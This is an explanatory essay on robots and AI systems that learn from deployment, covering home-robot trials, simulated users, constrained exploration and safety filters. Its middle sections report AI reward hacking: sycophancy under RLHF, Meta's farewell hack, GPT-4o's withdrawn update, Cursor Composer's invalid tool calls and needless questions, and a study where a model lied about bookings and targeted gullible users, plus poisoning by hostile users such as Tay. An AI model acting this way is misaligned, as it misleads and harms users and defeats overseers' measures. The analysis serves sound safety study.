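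On 17 September 2026 Figure announced Helix 2.5, a neural network that applies the same idea to housework. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) explains that its predecessor, Helix 02, depended on data from the places where the robot would later work. The company pretrained Helix 2.5 on Index, its collection of human behaviour, and then trained it for three tasks with data from other locations. People film their daily activities for Index with a phone app or wearable cameras, according to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. More than 86,000 people do so in a week, and together they add about 35 minutes of video every second, equivalent to 2,100 people filming at any given moment.

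Figure then took its robot to 30 homes it had rented in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company had set the scoring rules beforehand. It used one unchanging version of the network for each task, gave no credit for partial completion, and counted any human intervention for safety as a failure. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, gives the results for each task.

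| Task | What counted as success | Successes in 140 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy the living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket, within a minute per toy | 56 (40%) |
| Fold towels | Four towels folded with their corners within an inch of each other, then put in a basket, within three minutes per towel | 87 (62%) |
| Make the bed | Pillows and both top corners of the duvet in the upper third of the bed, with the fabric smooth, within a minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 (67%) |

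The robot completed 237 of the 420 trials, or 56%. A network with the same design and task data, but no pretraining on Index, succeeded in about 9% (Леви gives 8.3%). Since the pretraining was the only difference, the comparison is good evidence that recordings of people in other places can replace much on-site data collection. However, the figures are the company's own, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that they have not yet been independently peer reviewed.

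Scoring only whole tasks understates how reliably the robot performed each step. If the robot was equally likely to succeed with each of the four towels, and the attempts were independent, a 62% success rate for the set implies about 89% per towel, since 0.89⁴ is roughly 0.62. By the same reasoning, 40% for 14 toys implies about 94% per toy. A 94% success rate would still be bad in a corridor. If the invented hospital's robots handled 94% of their 2,000 daily encounters well, they would mishandle 120 a day.

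极客公园 reports that two other robot developers criticised the results. Tony Zhao, who runs the rival company Sunday Robotics, said that useful work takes reliability as well as generalisation, the ability to cope with new situations. Nikolai Ensslen called the numbers proof that imitation learning cannot generalise. That seems too strong, because a rise from 9% to 56% in homes the robot had never entered is some generalisation, however unreliable. Zhao's objection is harder to answer, and Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure itself cautions that nobody has solved general humanoid robotics.

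Figure hopes that more video will close the gap. It trained the network on four sizes of Index, each double the last, and the error in predicting the robot's next action fell every time. The company could predict the fourth result very closely from the first three. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to freeze a policy before deploying it among people. But the curve only measures how well the network predicts movements, and better predictions of where a hand goes next do not guarantee that the robot will finish making a bed, let alone behave well around people.

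*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) removed a layer of training by having a general vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text, direct a Unitree G1 humanoid in a kitchen it had never seen. The model, OpenAI's GPT Astra, chose from a library of ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up or opening a drawer, and did not control the robot's joints itself. After each skill, it received a report of what had happened, so it could change its plan if the skill had failed.

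The robot first explored the kitchen, and the system built a three-dimensional replica from the robot's scans and photographs. A person then told the robot they had forgotten their medicine and asked it to fetch the medicine and throw out a spoiled carton. The medicine was out of sight, so the system searched its stored pictures for the right drawer. The robot brought the person the medicine and threw the carton away. In the other task, it tidied coffee bags and more cartons. The researchers used no training data from that kitchen and did no further policy learning.

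HomeBody was demonstrated on two tasks in one kitchen, which doesn't show how often it would fail. It adapted to the kitchen by storing the room's contents in memory, while its policy stayed the same. A hospital robot could store "keep to the window side at the lifts" in a similar way, so it wouldn't have to learn this by bumping into people.

Helix 2.5 and HomeBody, however, are tests of household tasks, not of social conduct. Handing over the medicine was the only step in any of these tasks that involved dealing with a person, and nobody scored how well the robot did it. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), calls working in unseen places the holy grail of robotics. Working in unseen places among strangers is harder, and these results give little evidence about whether robots can do it.

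### How developers make simulated people

To practise social behaviour before deployment, a system needs others to interact with. Navigation robots usually practise among simulated pedestrians that follow a script. In one common script, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), each pedestrian checks whether its current velocity would cause a collision within the next few seconds. If so, it makes half of the correction needed, on the assumption that the other pedestrian will make the other half.

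ORCA's assumption that each party does half of the avoiding causes errors when a person doesn't move aside. Suppose a robot and a visitor are heading straight for each other and must move apart sideways at 0.4 m/s to pass safely. Under ORCA, each moves aside at 0.2 m/s, so after two seconds they are 80 cm apart. If the visitor is looking at a phone and doesn't move aside, and the robot has learned to rely on the visitor's half, they are only 40 cm apart after two seconds, which may be too little for them to pass without colliding.

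Su, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Offline Pre-Training with Online Fine-Tuning*, criticise ORCA for a related reason. ORCA computes one step at a time from current positions and velocities, so it misses much of how pedestrians behave. A robot can become much better at dealing with scripted pedestrians than with people, as happened in the April 2026 pedestrian experiment.

Developers can also replay the recorded paths of real pedestrians. The movements are realistic but fixed, so the robot learns how people walk when it isn't there. If it blocks somebody's way, the replayed figure walks through it, because the person in the recording had a clear path.

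For systems that talk, a language model can play the person. The developer gives the model a character, a situation and a private aim. In the hospital, it might play a visitor who is late, hard of hearing and unwilling to admit to being lost. The system in training talks to this character, and another language model scores the conversation, for example on whether the visitor got directions and whether the exchange was pleasant. Reinforcement learning then makes the remarks that led to high scores more likely. A single score for the whole conversation would reward a rude remark as long as the visitor found the ward, so it helps to score each remark separately.

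A simulated user can be unrealistic because developers can describe only the kinds of people they have thought of. The language model may also play the character inaccurately. Companies train language models to be helpful, so they are likely to reply patiently and in full sentences. A simulated user who always replied could not have taught the Instagram agent which questions people ignore.

The language model that scores the conversations is another weak point. If it also plays the visitor, the system in training may learn only to produce what that model rates highly. A developer can estimate the size of this problem by having real people take part in a sample of the same conversations and comparing their replies and ratings with the model's.

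One advantage of simulation is that it can supply far more rare cases than a real corridor. The invented hospital's robots might meet somebody on crutches a few times a day, while a simulator can produce ten thousand such encounters overnight, including falls. How useful this practice is depends on how well the developer knows the way people on crutches move, and recordings from real hospitals would help with that.

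### Pretraining followed by a little adaptation

A middle course between the two positions is for a system to learn most of its behaviour beforehand and adjust a little on site. Su and colleagues did this for robots in crowds, training a policy on recorded runs and then letting it continue learning by interaction. Their main concern was distribution shift, where the situations in use differ from those in the training data. No set of recordings covers everything pedestrians do, and a policy can fail badly in situations the recordings leave out.

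Their policy network chooses the next movement based on the recent past and a target called the return-to-go, which is the total reward still to come. Anyone can calculate this number from a recording of a finished run, but somebody has to supply it when the robot is in use, and a bad choice makes the robot pushy.

In this study, the robot receives a reward of 2 for arriving. If the discount factor is 0.99, the return-to-go is 2 × 0.99²⁰ = 1.64 when the robot is 20 steps from its destination. In a crowded corridor, a considerate trip over the same distance might take 40 steps, for a return-to-go of 2 × 0.99⁴⁰ = 1.34. If the developer has fixed the target at 1.64, the robot will choose movements like those that led to fast arrivals in the recordings, such as driving at a gap that people are about to close.

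Su and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict a realistic target from how the pedestrians are moving. They also mixed old recordings with new experience during the adjustment, so that a run of bad encounters would not dominate the updates. They report more successful trips and fewer collisions than with rival methods. But the adjustment also took place in simulation, so the study shows that a pretrained policy can adapt to other simulated crowds, but not whether it can adapt to real ones.

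A developer could make the on-site adaptation much smaller than this. The hospital robots might adjust only a few settings, such as the preferred side of each corridor and the distance to keep behind a walking person. Staff could supply many of these in an afternoon, and the robots could learn others by observation. If 17 of the first 20 people in a corridor keep to the right, that is strong evidence that the right is the preferred side, and no robot has to test the left. Trial and error would then be necessary only for settings that depend on how people respond to the robot, and these may be few.

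### What each side would have to show

Those who favour a frozen policy would need a test like Figure's, but with people in it. They could take one fixed policy to 30 hospitals, set the marking rules beforehand, and count every safety intervention as a failure. A success rate of 56% would be far too low. The score would also have to reflect how people fared, for instance how often somebody had to stop or step back to let a robot through. The policy would have to do well with patients on crutches as well as with the average visitor, and do so again six months later, when the staff had got used to the robots and changed their own behaviour.

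Those who favour learning on site would have to show that it works better than a frozen policy that includes the local facts a developer can get by asking and watching, and that is occasionally replaced with a version trained on recordings from the hospital. Comparing it only with the policy as first delivered would be unfair. They would also have to count the errors that the robots make while learning. Since learning on site imposes those errors on people who never agreed to them, it seems reasonable to leave the burden of proof with those who favour it.

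Suppose, as an invented example, that the frozen policy mishandles 2% of the hospital's encounters, or 40 a day. A learning policy mishandles 4% for its first ten days and 1% after that. It makes 400 extra errors in the first ten days, then 20 fewer a day than the frozen policy, so it needs another 20 days to make up the difference. If all errors are equally serious, people are better off only from day 31. If a new rota or a relocated ward changed the traffic every month, the robots would have to start learning again just as people began to benefit. If nothing ever changed, the hospital could freeze the learned policy after day ten and would no longer need online learning.

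## What goes wrong when people's reactions are the reward

The hospital calculation depends on a learning policy eventually making fewer errors than a frozen one. That happens only if the reward measures what people need, and few systems that learn among people can measure that directly. They record reactions, such as a reply, a thumbs-up or an edit that a programmer kept, and treat them as signs that the person benefited. Those signs are usually right, but training favours any behaviour that brings the reaction, whether or not it helps the person. This can lead to reward hacking, where a system raises the measured reward without doing what the developer wanted the reward to measure.

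A system rewarded by people's reactions can fail in four ways. It can learn to please people instead of helping them. It can game the pipeline, the software that turns reactions into rewards. It can exploit a minority of users who reward bad behaviour. Finally, hostile users can deliberately teach it to misbehave.

### How approval and benefit come apart

Companies often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate replies, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. One common side effect is sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate how far training shifts a model towards it. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each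 reply by a factor that grows with its reward:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here e is about 2.718, and β measures how hard the training pushes towards reward rather than staying close to the original policy. The results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a new lump can't be serious because it doesn't hurt, and asks whether to skip the doctor. Before training, the chatbot agrees 20% of the time and recommends an appointment 80% of the time. Users give a thumbs-up to 60% of the agreeing replies but only 40% of the recommendations, and these approval rates are the rewards. With β at 5, agreeing gets a weight of 0.2 × e³ = 4.02 and recommending gets 0.8 × e² = 5.91. After training, the chatbot agrees 4.02 / (4.02 + 5.91) = 40% of the time.

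| Strength of training (β) | Chatbot agrees | Chatbot recommends an appointment | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 44% |
| 5 | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| 10 | 65% | 35% | 53% |
| 20 | 93% | 7% | 59% |

In this example, a developer who watched only the approval rate would see it rise steadily while the share of users who got the right advice fell from 80% to 7%. This happened even though every user voted honestly and nobody intended to build a system that flatters people.

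The drift also depends on the starting policy. When β is small, the change is roughly β times the two starting probabilities times the difference in reward, or β × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 in the example. A model that almost never agrees with a false belief therefore drifts very little at first. But under strong training, even a rare reply can become the most common one if its reward is high enough.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. For these questions, the researchers then had a language model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one. The more answers the model wrote,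 the more often the chosen one agreed with the user. On the other questions, the same procedure reduced agreement, so the fault lay in the reward rather than in the optimisation.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model endorses a false belief. In the lump example, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the drift exactly. Such cases are hard to recognise automatically, since a reply can endorse a belief just by leaving something out. Shapira and colleagues prove that their version of the penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they have not yet tested whether it preserves the other benefits of training.

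They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake. A paid rater reading about the lump doesn't have one to worry about. If the conjecture is right, learning from live users is riskier than learning from paid raters, because live users nearly always rate answers to their own questions.

### Pleasing people instead of helping them

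Meta tried this kind of training with users of its Meta AI chatbot, who can put a heart on a reply they like. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety, then compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million user prompts.

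| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. At the same time, the helpfulness score, which comes from a model trained on expert judgements, fell by 16%. The paper's introduction describes the training as "maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with that drop.

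People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. Training therefore rewarded farewells as if they made conversations go well. The result was a reward hack in which the most heavily trained chatbot began saying goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes in every reply. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

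Han and colleagues also found that their reward model sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal. They could not filter this bias out of the data, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

Pleasing replies can also do harm beyond the conversation. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people considered a conflict with somebody else and received either sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI replies. Those who got sycophantic replies rated them 0.63 points higher for quality and were 0.82 points more willing to use the AI again. They also felt more strongly that they were in the right and were 1.34 points less willing to repair the conflict. The other person in the conflict did not rate the replies, and a system trained on the quality ratings would have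 learned to make reconciliation less likely.

Real conversations show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for those that could distort a user's view of reality or in which the user handed a moral judgement or personal decision to the AI. Severe distortion of reality, the most common severe problem, was possible in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

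This correlation doesn't prove that users liked the harmful part. But users can approve of a response and regret it later, which is a problem for any reward based on immediate reactions. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would have trained the model to write more messages like it.

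### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. It withdrew the update later that month. The company soon acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that the update had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous", and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

A second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It also changed the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI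 did not publish a comparison with and without the votes, so it is uncertain how much they contributed to the change in behaviour.

The update passed OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are run without live users, and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Neither measured sycophancy. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had added to the training, so if users vote for flattering answers, the test will favor those answers too.

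Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite these subjective warnings because users in the test had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear to OpenAI. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Among other fixes, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. This is sensible but difficult, because developers have to wait to measure long-term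 satisfaction and then work out which replies affected it.

This was versioned learning, so OpenAI could restore the previous version within days. Testing before release did not prevent the failure, because the testers and the users in the A/B test were judging different things and OpenAI trusted the users.

### Gaming the pipeline at Cursor

Before Cursor trained Composer on live users' reactions, it did the same with Tab, the model that suggests the next edit as somebody types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of Tab's reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. As with the handshake robot, these numbers set a threshold. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion has an expected reward of

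0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent whenever p is below 25%. Cursor wanted this, because bad suggestions distract programmers. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers would have accepted roughly as many suggestions as before while rejecting far fewer, assuming the same amount of typing. Here the reaction was a good measure of what people wanted.

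Composer carries out longer, harder tasks in the editor. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported A/B tests of how the five-hour training rounds described earlier had changed Composer 1.5. The measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These improvements are modest, and the account gives neither baselines nor the number of users. The measures also probably resemble the reactions Composer was trained on, in which case they aren't independent evidence of quality.

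Composer also learned two reward hacks. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so these examples never received a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This probably happened because each penalty made ordinary failures less likely, while invalid calls went unpenalized and made up a growing share of attempts. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

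In the other hack, Composer asked needless clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. If its reward worked like the simplified one for Tab, an edit with a 20% chance of acceptance would have an expected reward of −0.05, and asking a question would earn 0. Asking would be the better choice however many questions the user had already answered. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the rate of editing would have fallen sharply if nobody had intervened. Staff noticed the change through monitoring and changed the reward formula.

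Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users than in a simulator, but they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulator just gets a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done will object. They say each attempted hack is therefore, in effect, a bug report.

Their own examples give this argument little support. A user may well have been annoyed by a broken tool call, but the pipeline discarded those examples, so the annoyance could not affect training. Each clarifying question may have looked reasonable to the person who received it, and the problem became visible only in a chart of many users' sessions.

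The argument holds for faults that users notice in time. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A programmer will soon object to code that crashes, but code with a security hole can sit in a project for months and still count as a success. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it produces a better model by definition. That is true, but a reward hack gives us reason to doubt that the reward does capture what users want.

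Composer's developers expect it to take on longer background tasks, with users checking the results every few hours. Feedback would then be rarer but would concern finished work. This should reduce the reward for some hacks, such as asking a string of questions, which leaves the user with nothing to accept. It would not help with faults that users miss when they check the result.

### Learning whom to mislead

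A system that can tell people apart can learn to treat them differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives an early demonstration of this. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. Each round used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as negative ones.

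In the first experiments, every user was assumed to reward bad behaviour. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging people to gamble or take drugs in conversations that resembled therapy. When a booking tool failed, it told users that their booking had gone through. It also agreed with extreme political opinions and played down the risks of harmful choices.

They then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model's background notes described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. After training, the model encouraged harmful habits in the gameable users and gave appropriate advice to the vast majority of the others.

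Gameable users could have this effect despite being only 2% of users because the training used only the best and worst rated conversations. The positive examples were the best rated sixteenth, or 6.25%, of conversations. If every conversation with a gameable user landed in that group, those users would supply 32% of the positive examples. Treating both groups of users alike would also have brought less reward, since the other users gave harmful replies low ratings.

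The model also learned to target gameable users without the notes about gullibility. In follow-up tests, half the users were gameable. In one version, the two groups differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to mislead the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes called them gullible. In another version, the two groups' conversations began identically, so the model had to tell them apart by how they responded. It often confused the two groups, so it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

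Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but the harmful behaviour hardly declined. The model did score better on published safety tests, which made the problem harder to detect. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model went from lying about bookings to more subtly talking users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

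Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often missed the harmful behavior. When only 2% of users were gameable, training left the model's scores unchanged. Reading the model's written reasoning might not have helped, because it almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good.

The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. The researchers chose situations in which bad behaviour would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that some were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but all the models tested are small and old by 2026 standards. No one seems to have directly replicated the experiment in 2025 or 2026, and repeating it with real users would mean knowingly exposing vulnerable people to harmful advice.

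The closest evidence from live systems is indirect. At Meta, training on hearts raised the number of hearts most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where some users may be lonely or dependent. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, and these conversations were more likely to have the potential for harm. Together, the studies suggest that vulnerable users are present in the data and that their approval can reward the wrong behavior, but neither shows that a deployed model learned to pick out vulnerable people.

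The same problem could arise in a corridor. Suppose the invented hospital rewards its robots for quick trips without collisions, and 2% of the people they meet, or 40 a day, are frail patients who step aside in alarm when a robot comes close. Most visitors don't move, so driving close to them saves no time. The robots could learn to drive straight at people who walk slowly, because frightened patients clear the way and make trips faster.

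### Hostile teachers

Some users give misleading reactions on purpose. The best-known case is Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) says that the company had given Tay filters, studied how different groups of users responded to it and tested it under varied conditions. Within 24 hours of the release, "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" exploited a weakness that Microsoft had overlooked. Tay posted racist and sexist messages, and the company took it offline.

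Little is documented about how Tay learned, though people often cite it as a machine that learned bigotry from the public. Its website said that it got smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Microsoft said in its statement that it expected the AI to improve through interaction, but did not explain how, or whether Tay's underlying model changed at all that day.

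At least some of Tay's offensive posts required no learning. The student newspaper article *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (Johns Hopkins News-Letter, 2016) reports that Tay would post whatever users wrote after "repeat after me". eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* says that Tay began by parroting people and ended up generating offensive posts of its own. Those later posts may have come from learning, but a chatbot can also produce such posts without learning, by using material it already had to respond to a hostile conversation. Tay is therefore weak evidence about the effects of online learning, though it is good evidence that strangers will organise to corrupt a public chatbot.

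After taking the chatbot offline, Microsoft accidentally released it again on 30 March during testing, and it posted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments on small language models that one ordinary user, acting alone, could use votes to plant false claims or unsafe coding habits that then reached all users, with little effect on general test scores. Honest users may never vote on the subject an attacker chooses, so their votes may not outweigh the malicious ones, as developers often hope they will.

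### What average scores can reveal

The developer of a learning system usually watches averages, such as the share of replies users approve of. Some kinds of failure show up in these averages more clearly than others.

| Failure | Average approval | Other averages |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasing instead of helping | Rises, which makes the failure look like progress | A separate measure of helpfulness or accuracy can fall, as at Meta |
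| Gaming the pipeline | May rise or stay level | Counts of particular behaviours can reveal it, such as how often Composer edits code |
| Exploiting a minority | Rises slightly | Hardly change, because most people are treated well |
| Hostile teachers | May hardly change | Hardly change if the attack concerns a narrow subject |

Averages can therefore expose pleasing and pipeline gaming if the developer measures something other than the reward. But the developer has to choose that measure before anyone knows how the system will game the reward. Meta could count farewells only after somebody had read enough conversations to notice them.

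Exploitation of a small minority of users is much harder to detect than exploitation of most users, whether reviewers rely on average approval or on a random sample of conversations. Suppose that 98% of a chatbot's users approve of 70% of its replies, both before and after training. The other 2% approve of 40% before training and 90% afterwards, because the chatbot has begun to encourage their worst ideas. Average approval rises only from 69.4% to 70.4%. Even if the chatbot gave harmful advice in every conversation with the susceptible users, and in no others, a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none of it (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

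Separate figures for each group would reveal the harm only if the developer had picked the right groups. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues where users differed only in their favourite colour, a developer who broke the results down by age, sex or disability would have seen nothing unusual.

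## Algorithms that keep exploration within limits

Even with a reward that measures exactly what people need, a system learning by plain trial and error can harm people, because it finds out that an action is bad only by taking it. Suppose one of the invented hospital's robots estimates the value of squeezing past a patient on crutches at 0.50 and of waiting at 0.30. With the earlier step size of 0.2 and collision reward of −0.25, hitting the patient lowers the value of squeezing past to 0.50 + 0.2 × (−0.25 − 0.50) = 0.35. That is still above 0.30, so the robot squeezes past the next patient too. It starts to wait only after a second collision lowers the value to 0.23.

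A harsher penalty reduces the number of collisions but can't bring it to zero. With a reward of −5, a single collision would lower the value to −0.60, but the penalty enters the calculation only after the robot has hit somebody. *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) notes that a robot learning without a model of its surroundings cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) concludes that this is intolerable where people work closely with the robot as it learns.

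The developer therefore has to give the system some knowledge of danger before it starts. This can be a limit on how much harm it may cause, a rule that blocks certain actions, or recorded examples of things going wrong.

### A budget for harm

Constrained learning gives the system a measure of harm, called the cost, in addition to the reward. The aim is to maximise the expected reward while keeping the expected cost at or below a budget, d. If a delivery robot's collisions only reduced its reward, it could make up for them with enough extra deliveries, but extra deliveries cannot make up for exceeding the budget.

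A common way to enforce the budget is to train on the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is a penalty multiplier. After each round of training, the algorithm adjusts it:

new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (measured cost − d))

In the hospital, the cost might be 1 whenever a robot comes within 0.5 m of a person, with a budget of 0.02 per encounter, which allows 40 close passes a day. The table shows invented figures for the first four days, with one round of training a day, a step size of 10 and λ starting at 0.

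| Day | Encounters that were too close | Close passes | λ at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 240 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 7% | 140 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3% | 60 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1% | 20 | 1.5 |

The method eventually brings the robots within the budget. But λ rises only after they have exceeded it, so people experience 460 close passes in four days instead of the permitted 160. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many constrained algorithms ensure safety only once training has converged, and may break the limit before then.

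The limit also applies only to an average. In the earlier example, 40 of the 2,000 people the robots meet each day are frail patients. A policy that came too close to every one of them and to nobody else would meet the budget exactly. Weighting the cost by severity doesn't solve this. If a broken hip counted as 1,000 close passes, an average cost of 0.02 would still permit one broken hip every 50,000 encounters, or one every 25 days. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object that constrained learning can permit rare but catastrophic failures.

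### Keeping to the budget from the start

Recent algorithms aim to stay within the budget in every training episode. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts with a cautious policy, which might come from a simulator and must stay within the budget under every plausible model of how the robot moves. Before each new action, the algorithm adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if the robot takes that action and then switches to the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over.

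Suppose the budget for an episode is 10 and the robot has used 6. If the forecast is 3, the total is 9 and the robot may try the new action. If the forecast is 5, the total is 11 and the cautious policy takes over. The forecast becomes less pessimistic as the algorithm gathers data, so the new policy gets to act more often.

Wendl and colleagues tested this on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car chose an action 60 times a second, and they repeated the training from five random starting points. The car stayed within its budget throughout and ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy.

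Vignola and colleagues used a similar car but a different method. Their algorithm builds several models of how the car might respond to its controls, and the car may try only policies that meet the budget in every model. The car again stayed within its budget throughout learning. A version that used an average of the cost estimates incurred higher costs.

These are strong results for learning on a physical machine, but the cars were not tested near people. In the second experiment, the cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions with the obstacle, so a gentle bump would use less of the budget than a hard one. That measure is reasonable for tyres, but not necessarily for people. Both guarantees concern the expected cost of an episode rather than what happens at each moment, and both methods assume that the machine can return to a starting position between episodes. Neither method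 could begin from nothing because, as Vignola and colleagues explain, no policy can be certified as safe without some prior knowledge of how the machine behaves.

### Filters that replace unsafe actions

A safety filter is a separate component that checks each proposed action and replaces any that would break a stated limit. Even if the policy proposing the actions is completely untrained, the limit will hold as long as the filter works.

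One common type uses a control barrier function, a quantity h that must stay at or above zero. For a hospital robot, h could be the distance to the nearest person minus 0.5 m. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the developer chooses. The smaller h gets, the more slowly the robot may reduce it further. With α at 1 per second, a robot 1.5 m from somebody standing still has an h of 1.0 m, so it may approach at up to 1.0 m/s. At 0.8 m it may approach at 0.3 m/s, and at 0.5 m it has to stop. A robot that always used the full permitted speed would close 63% of the remaining gap in each second and never quite reach the limit.

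When the policy outputs a forbidden action, the filter replaces it with the nearest allowed one. Suppose a patient stands 0.8 m directly ahead of the robot, and the policy outputs 0.7 m/s forwards and 0.2 m/s to the left. The filter cuts the forward speed to 0.3 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, because at that moment only the forward movement brings the robot closer to the patient.

If a person walks toward the robot at 1.6 m/s, h falls by 1.6 m every second even if the robot stands still. At 1.5 m the filter lets h fall by only 1.0 m per second, so the robot has to retreat at 0.6 m/s.

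| Distance | h | If the person stands still | If the person approaches at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | Approach at up to 1.0 m/s | Retreat at 0.6 m/s or faster |
| 1.1 m | 0.6 m | Approach at up to 0.6 m/s | Retreat at 1.0 m/s or faster |
| 0.8 m | 0.3 m | Approach at up to 0.3 m/s | Retreat at 1.3 m/s or faster |
| 0.5 m | 0 m | Stop | Retreat at 1.6 m/s or faster |

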